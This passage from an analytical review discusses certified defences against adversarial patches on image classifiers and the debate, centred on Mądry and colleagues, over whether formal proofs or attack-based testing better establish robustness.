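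This matters for tools such as LIME, which remove parts of a picture to find which parts a prediction depends on. When the colour of the mask changed, LIME's explanations for the ResNet agreed with each other little more than random ones would. But the bias cannot explain the whole gap in the patch experiments, because all the base classifiers in the patch paper were trained on masked pictures, and Jain and colleagues found that such training reduced the ResNet's bias.

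Balasubramanian and Feizi later showed, in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, that convolutional networks can handle missing regions without retraining. Their method carries the mask through every layer and fills in the average of the neighbouring values at its edge, so that the filters do not respond to an artificial border. A ResNet-50 with this change kept more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet with up to half of each picture removed at random. Transformers were still more robust. Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that better masking could help patch defences but report no certified accuracies, so it is unknown how much of the remaining six-point gap their method would close.

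### Fewer tokens and fewer columns

The transformer's advantage in speed is clearer. With the usual tokens of 16 by 16 pixels, a full picture has 196 tokens, while a strip 19 pixels wide touches 28 of them, or 42 in a few positions. Salman and colleagues drop the masked tokens after recording each token's position, so the remaining ones keep their place in the picture. The computation needed to exchange information between tokens grows with the square of their number, while the computation in the other layers grows in proportion to it. The other layers account for most of the computation here, so the running time is roughly proportional to the strip's width. The smoothed ViT-B is almost five times faster than the smoothed ResNet-50, despite having more than three times as many weights.

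Striding saves more time by using only every s-th column. At s = 10, the base classifier labels 23 copies instead of 224. The patch also touches fewer of them, so the bound changes. The appendix to the 2021 preprint gives the new bound as ⌈(m + s − 1)/s⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This can't be right, because at s = 1 it gives m instead of m + b − 1. The slip may come from notation, since Levine and Feizi use s for the width of the strip. Direct counting gives

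Δ = ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉

because the starting positions that overlap the patch form a run of m + b − 1, and the defence uses every s-th position.

The published accuracies fit the corrected formula. With b = 19 and s = 10, patches 23 pixels wide (1% of the picture) and 32 pixels wide (2%) both touch at most 5 strips, so they require the same lead, and ViT-B scores 36.9% against both. The printed formula would give 4 and 5 strips, which would require different leads. This suggests a misprint in the appendix rather than an error in the experiments.

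The corrected formula can still undercount the strips a patch touches near the edge of the picture, because 224 is not a multiple of 10. If the strips start at pixels 0, 10, and so on up to 220, and wrap round like the full set, the last and first starting points are only 4 pixels apart. A 32-pixel patch near the left edge can then touch 6 strips. The safe threshold would be the one for 3% patches, where ViT-B scores 31.4%, so its certified accuracy against 2% patches would lie between 31.4% and 36.9%. The results that use every column do not have this problem.

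### Are the smoothed models a "viable alternative"?

Salman and colleagues conclude that certified models are now a "viable alternative" to standard ones. They cite high ordinary accuracy, a record certified accuracy and a running time only 2 to 5 times that of a ResNet-50, but no single model achieves all three. The model with 73.2% ordinary and 38.2% certified accuracy takes 88 times as long as a ResNet-50. A strided ViT-S takes only twice as long, but its ordinary accuracy is 62.2% and its certified accuracy is 30.3%. The best compromise is probably the strided ViT-B with b = 37, which scores one or two points below the slowest model on each measure and takes nearly nine times as long as a ResNet-50.

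The choice of comparison also makes the results look better. An ordinary accuracy of 73.2% is close to the 76.1% of a plain ResNet-50, but someone who can run ViT-B could use it without smoothing and get 81.8%. Smoothing lowers ViT-B's accuracy by about 12 points at b = 19 and 9 points at b = 37. Even the best smoothed model is certified on only about half of the pictures it classifies correctly. These models improve greatly on earlier certified defences, but they would suit only users who value the guarantee enough to accept more errors on ordinary pictures.

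The guarantee also covers only one patch. Two separate 32-pixel patches could touch 100 strips, so the leading class would need to be more than 200 votes ahead out of 224. Nor does the guarantee cover faint changes spread over the whole picture. In a test on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi found that a smoothed network was somewhat less accurate under such an attack than an undefended one. Salman and colleagues warn that the guarantee shows a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A wrong prediction can also have a large lead, and a user who sees only the certificate may trust the prediction too much.

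### Later defences: right answers or warnings

Researchers distinguish certified recovery, which guarantees the right answer whatever the patch contains, from certified detection, which guarantees either the right answer or a warning. Salman and colleagues' method provides recovery. Detection is easier, so its much higher percentages are not comparable with those for recovery.

A typical detector slides a small mask over the picture so that, wherever the patch is, at least one masked copy hides it completely. If all copies receive the same label, the detector returns that label. Otherwise, it gives a warning. If all masked copies of the clean picture receive the right label, the copy that hides the patch will still receive it, so the attacker can make the copies disagree but can't make them all agree on a wrong label. The attacker can still set off warnings at will, and the system then needs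 some other way to decide.

The table compares results on ImageNet for patches covering 2% of the picture. PatchVeto is an early version of the method now called PatchCensor, and its figures come from Li and colleagues.

| Method | Guarantee | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, ViT-B, b = 37 | right answer | 73.2% | 38.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | right answer | 78.6% | 41.7% |
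| Li and colleagues, large model | right answer | 74.1% | 45.4% |
| PatchVeto | right answer or warning | 81.8% | 67.2% |
| Li and colleagues, detector | right answer or warning | 83.7% | 74.6% |

The ordinary accuracy of Li and colleagues' detector is measured on the network without the agreement check. With the check, only 74.6% of clean pictures get a right answer and no warning.

Both recovery methods keep the column vote and improve the base classifier. Chen and colleagues train it in stages to reconstruct hidden parts of the picture from narrower and narrower strips. Li and colleagues start from a masked autoencoder, a transformer that has already learned to fill in missing regions. With a base model the same size as Salman and colleagues', their method added about two points of certified accuracy, and a larger model added about five more.

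PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, recovers the right label with masks instead of votes. It certifies a picture if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks. Given a patched version of that picture, PatchCleanser first applies each mask alone. If all the labels agree, they are right, because one of the masks hides the patch. If some disagree with the majority, it adds a second mask to each of those copies, trying every mask in turn, and accepts a copy's label only if it never changes. A wrong label changes when the second mask hides the patch, while a copy whose first mask already hides the patch keeps the right label. If no label passes this test, the majority label is right.

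Masking of this kind now certifies more pictures than voting does, according to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*. However, the defender must choose a maximum patch size in advance, because a mask has to cover the whole patch. In a column vote, the lead determines this maximum instead. With b = 19, for example, no patch up to 56 pixels wide can overturn a lead of 150 votes. Masking can also be slow. *PatchCURE* (2023) treats PatchCleanser as one extreme of a family of defences that trade certified accuracy against speed.

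PatchCleanser works with any classifier, but how many images it can certify depends heavily on the classifier. Saxena and Verma (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that it certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of traffic signs with normally trained networks. A single mask can hide the small symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. Salman and colleagues had noted that their own method may similarly fail when only a small region of the picture identifies the object. When Saxena and Verma trained a ResNet-50 on signs covered by pairs of masks, its certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, but its accuracy under actual patch attacks rose only from 74.6% to 85.7%. Much of the gain in certified accuracy may therefore reflect an improvement in what the method can prove rather than a more robust classifier.

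The column vote still has the practical advantage that it can certify a picture that may already contain a patch. The user of a classifier wants to know whether the clean original of such a picture would have received the same label. The original differs from the received picture only inside the patch, so a lead of more than 2Δ on the received picture guarantees that it would. *MRCert* (2026) notes that Salman and colleagues' method can issue this certificate for patched pictures, whereas an earlier masking defence could not. *MRCert* tries to add this ability to masking because the column vote is less accurate on clean pictures.

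## How does Mądry relate proofs to defences tested only by attack?

Since 2017 Mądry and his co-authors have treated proofs as better evidence of robustness than failed attacks, but they long relied on adversarial training because it gave more accurate and apparently more robust networks. Their confidence in it came largely from the conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. Exact verifiers have since shown how reliable PGD is on small networks.

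### What "guarantee" meant in 2017

Mądry and colleagues used the word "guarantee" in two ways. The first guarantee follows from a small worst-case loss in the min-max objective. The second concerns a "first-order adversary", an attacker who relies on gradients. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD resists all such attackers, which they wrote could lead to models with "guaranteed robustness".

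Mądry and colleagues compared this second guarantee to cryptography. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker can only run computations that take a feasible (polynomial) amount of time. Mądry and colleagues restricted the attacker's method instead, reasoning that researchers did not yet understand how hard many machine-learning problems are and that nearly everyone in the field optimises with gradients.

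The comparison with cryptography makes the conjecture about PGD look stronger than it is. A limit on an attacker's computing time covers every fast algorithm, including those not yet invented, while a limit to gradients leaves out attacks that already existed. One of these attacks showed that the MNIST network trained by Mądry and his colleagues was vulnerable to ℓ2 changes. Cryptographers can also often prove that breaking a scheme would require solving a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, whereas the evidence for the conjecture was purely experimental.

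In *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, the slides for a 2017 talk, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues said that a "key caveat" was that they had checked their attacks only from the first-order perspective, and that such methods might miss much stronger attacks. They also invited other researchers to break their model, "because we couldn't".

### Two tests with exact verifiers

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a network small enough for exact answers, with three layers of 24 hidden units and 97% accuracy on MNIST. They trained one copy normally and another adversarially. For each of ten test images and each of the nine wrong digits, they looked for the smallest ℓ∞ change that would make the network output that digit, which gave 90 cases per network.

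Each search started from an adversarial example found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient method designed to keep the change small. The team then used Reluplex, an exact verifier, to find a closer example or prove that none existed within a given distance. By repeating this in a binary search, they located the smallest successful change to within 0.001.

In the 35 of 90 cases where Reluplex finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average smallest change from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can overturn this result, as one could if it relied on attacks alone. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the adversarially trained network was easier to fool, by 12.8% on average. The 35 cases may also be unrepresentative. Over all 90, including those where Reluplex ran out of time, the smallest change found rose from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of 3.3, although some of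 these changes may not be the smallest possible.

The experiment also tested the Carlini–Wagner attack. On both networks, the changes it found were about 12% larger than necessary on average, which Carlini and colleagues took as support for the conjecture. But in many cases the smallest change was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's, because the gradient had initially led the attack away from it. Starting from random points nearby did not help much. A small first step towards the smallest change did help, but an attacker would already have to know that change to take the step. The examples that the attack missed resemble the isolated points that Mądry's team had said their 100,000 restarts could not rule out.

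Xiao and colleagues' results are less favourable to PGD. The table covers their small networks trained with the stability loss, which reduces the number of ReLUs that switch on and off. Its ranges for true robust accuracy come from the verifier.

| Setting | PGD accuracy | True robust accuracy | PGD overstates by at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.13% | 94.33–94.38% | 0.75 points |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 93.14% | 89.79–89.98% | 3.16 points |
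| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.05% | 80.68–81.70% | 10.35 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.92% | 45.93–47.79% | 2.13 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 26.78% | 20.27–22.74% | 4.04 points |

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, PGD was almost exactly right, unlike at ε = 0.3.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Carlini's team showed that adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, while Xiao's figures show how accurately PGD measures the result. Adversarial training also worked for Xiao's network, which had a true robust accuracy above 80% even at ε = 0.3, but PGD overestimated that accuracy.

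The studies also measured the attacks differently. Suppose an attack always makes a change 12% larger than necessary. At ε = 0.3 it will fail on every picture whose nearest adversarial example is between 0.268 and 0.3 away, although these pictures are all vulnerable. An average error of 12% in distance can therefore mean a large or small error in accuracy, depending on how many pictures fall in that band. At ε = 0.1 the band is only a third as wide, from 0.089 to 0.1. Adversarial training may even increase the number of pictures in the band, since it does little to improve the network on a picture once PGD fails there. Neither team tested this explanation.

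Xiao's figures do not refute the conjecture, because they come from a mixed-integer solver, which is not a gradient attack. A stronger gradient attack might find some of the examples that PGD missed. On the 2017 MNIST network, also at ε = 0.3, more steps and restarts lowered accuracy under PGD by 3.9 points. A similar drop on Xiao's network would close less than half of the gap. But the distinction matters little for security, since an attacker can run a solver too. On Xiao's network, the solver took about seven seconds per picture on average, including setup time.

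On harder problems, PGD can be the better attack. For the CIFAR-10 network trained without the stability loss at ε = 8/255, PGD gave an upper bound of 31.28% on robust accuracy, tighter than the 33.46% from the verifier, which often ran out of time.

### A preference with reservations

By 2018, Mądry and his co-authors no longer presented resistance to PGD as a way to obtain a guarantee. Xiao and colleagues, with Mądry as last author, gave as a reason for formal verification that nobody could yet be certain that even Mądry's own defence resisted every relevant attack. Salman and colleagues made a similar argument about adversarial patches in 2021, citing defences that had looked sound until stronger attacks appeared.

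In a December 2018 interview for MIT News' *3Q*, Mądry said that building guarantees into machine-learning systems has a cost, but that they are "necessary and not insurmountable". He meant more than proofs of robustness, since the remark ended an answer about making networks interpretable, and he had earlier discussed medical systems that fail because of errors in their training data. The interview therefore shows his general attitude but gives little evidence of how he ranked formal verification against adversarial training. It is the latest statement discussed here that he made alone, and it predates his work at OpenAI.

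In the chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* of their 2018 tutorial, Mądry and Zico Kolter measured the tradeoff by training similar MNIST networks, one on PGD examples and the other with interval bounds, and testing both at ε = 0.1. The interval bounds also supplied the proofs.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | PGD accuracy | Provable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples | 99.15% | 97.14% | 0% |
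| Interval bounds | 94.85% | 92.21% | 90.33% |

Interval bounds could not prove the first network robust on any picture, and became useful for it only when ε was about a thousand times smaller. The second network came with a guarantee, but it made six times as many errors on unaltered pictures and did worse against PGD. Kolter and Mądry concluded that both approaches were worth pursuing. They said PGD-trained networks seemed "genuinely robust" because their loss changes little around each picture, but acknowledged that this was no guarantee. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they put the best robust accuracy at 45% when measured by attacks and below 30% when proved.

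Their checks on the first network also show how easily an attack test can go wrong. They say one check used smaller steps than the original attack, but their code makes the steps five times larger. The result hardly changed, so the mistake probably did no harm here, but they never ran the finer search they describe.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide with nine authors including Mądry, states the preference for proofs most directly, calling provable approaches "preferable to only heuristic ones". Yet its checklist places the advice to try such approaches among items that apply to only a minority of evaluations. Their reservations are that most proof methods worked only on networks designed for them, and that the best heuristic defences often had "orders of magnitude better (estimated) robustness". They give no figures for this difference,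 and the CIFAR-10 results in the tutorial show a much smaller one.

Their other, more fundamental reservation is that a proof covers particular pictures, usually those in a test set, and does not cover the next picture the network will receive. They write that provable defences are therefore not provably correct in the way that some cryptographic algorithms are. Mądry had used cryptography in 2017 as a model for what resistance to PGD might offer, but two years later he and his co-authors were using it as a standard that even proofs did not meet.

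The guide leaves attack testing as the usual method. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined how well researchers were carrying it out. Mądry was the last of its four authors. The team tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them using only known techniques. Nearly all of these defences had already been tested by their inventors with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence.

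One of these defences seemed so well tested that they expected it to hold. It combines an ordinary classifier with a detector for each class, trained to reject altered pictures. The inventors' attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, although an attacker only has to fool the detector for the class that the classifier predicts. Correcting the attack lowered the defence's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11%.

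Tramèr and colleagues then asked why anyone should believe that 11% was close to the true figure. They acknowledged that without a certificate "our evaluation will ultimately always be empirical", but gave reasons for confidence, such as the defence's simplicity and the gain of only one more point from extra steps and restarts. Mądry's team had relied on the same kind of evidence in 2017. Xiao's results at ε = 0.3 are a reason to treat such evidence with caution, because an attack can miss isolated adversarial examples even after many restarts.

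### Do proofs end the arms race?

Jacob Steinhardt, who helped develop one of the first relaxation methods, made the strongest case for proofs. He argued that defences without proofs lead to an arms race because attackers often have more motivation and resources than defenders. *Provably Secure Machine Learning* (Steinhardt, 2017) traces three years of defences and attacks, ending with Mądry's network and the words "a secure network, finally??". He said that a proof would have saved those three years, and that proofs break the arms race and provide "absolute security", though only "for a given threat model".

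The arms race was still going on in 2024. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan had proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that shows a network noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first measured 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Their own attack reduced this to 11%. The rule for combining predictions had hidden the useful gradients, so they replaced it with a simple average, attacked that version, and used the resulting pictures against the original. They also averaged gradients over many runs to cancel out the added noise.

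The attackers made mistakes too. Fort found a bug in the first version of their report that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered pictures and checking them with a separate program.

They also write that every empirical defence ends up broken except those based on adversarial training. This complicates Steinhardt's choice between proofs and an arms race. Adversarial training has no proof of robustness, and better attacks have lowered its measured accuracy, but they have not broken it as they have so many other defences. That record is useful evidence for someone choosing a defence, even if it can't rule out a future attack.

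Critics of certification object that real attackers need not stay within the threat model. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a 2021 survey, describes the "Shadow Attack" by Ghiasi and colleagues. The attack changes a picture by more than the certified limit, though the changes are still hard for a person to see, and the defence then certifies a wrong label. The certificate is mathematically correct, since no small change to the altered picture would change its label, but it is misleading because the altered picture is already too far from the original.

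The survey presents this as breaking certified defences, but it is not a break by the standard of the 2019 guide, in which Carlini and colleagues say an attack must stay within the limits a defence claims to handle. They still consider attacks outside those limits useful, because they show that a defence may have little practical value. Steinhardt himself had ended his talk by asking whether researchers were verifying the right thing. He called ℓ∞ changes arbitrary and contrasted them with what people want to know, such as whether a car will crash.

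In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues defend certification but concede that few practitioners have adopted it. They acknowledge that the usual threat model is too weak, because real attackers can make larger changes, and also too strong, because it gives the attacker control of every pixel. They still regard robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. A verifier could not check a broader definition, such as "looks the same to a person", because it has no formal statement. If a second network judged the similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once.

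Mądry and his co-authors make a similar argument in the 2019 guide. They call the threat model "highly limited" but consider it almost certain that a network that fails under it will also fail under more realistic ones. This is convincing when the attacker can edit an image file, but less so when the attacker can only put a sticker on a road sign and can't make faint changes to every pixel. A patch certificate is closer to that threat than an ℓ∞ certificate.

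Mangal and colleagues also respond to the complaint in the guide that proofs cover only particular pictures. A system can run the certifier on every new picture and, if it gets no certificate, reject the picture or pass it to a person. As with the column vote, this works even if an attacker has already altered the picture within the limit. The certifier must be fast, though. Xiao's quickest small MNIST network took more than five seconds per picture to certify, including set-up, while the column vote produces its certificate along with the prediction.

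Their last argument is that the trade-off Mądry mentioned in 2018 is avoidable in principle. If pictures with different correct labels are always at least 2ε apart, they argue, some classifier exists that is accurate, robust and easy to certify. But the argument does not show how to train one. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, provable accuracy has hardly improved since interval bound propagation, so users who want a guarantee there still have to give up a great deal of ordinary accuracy.
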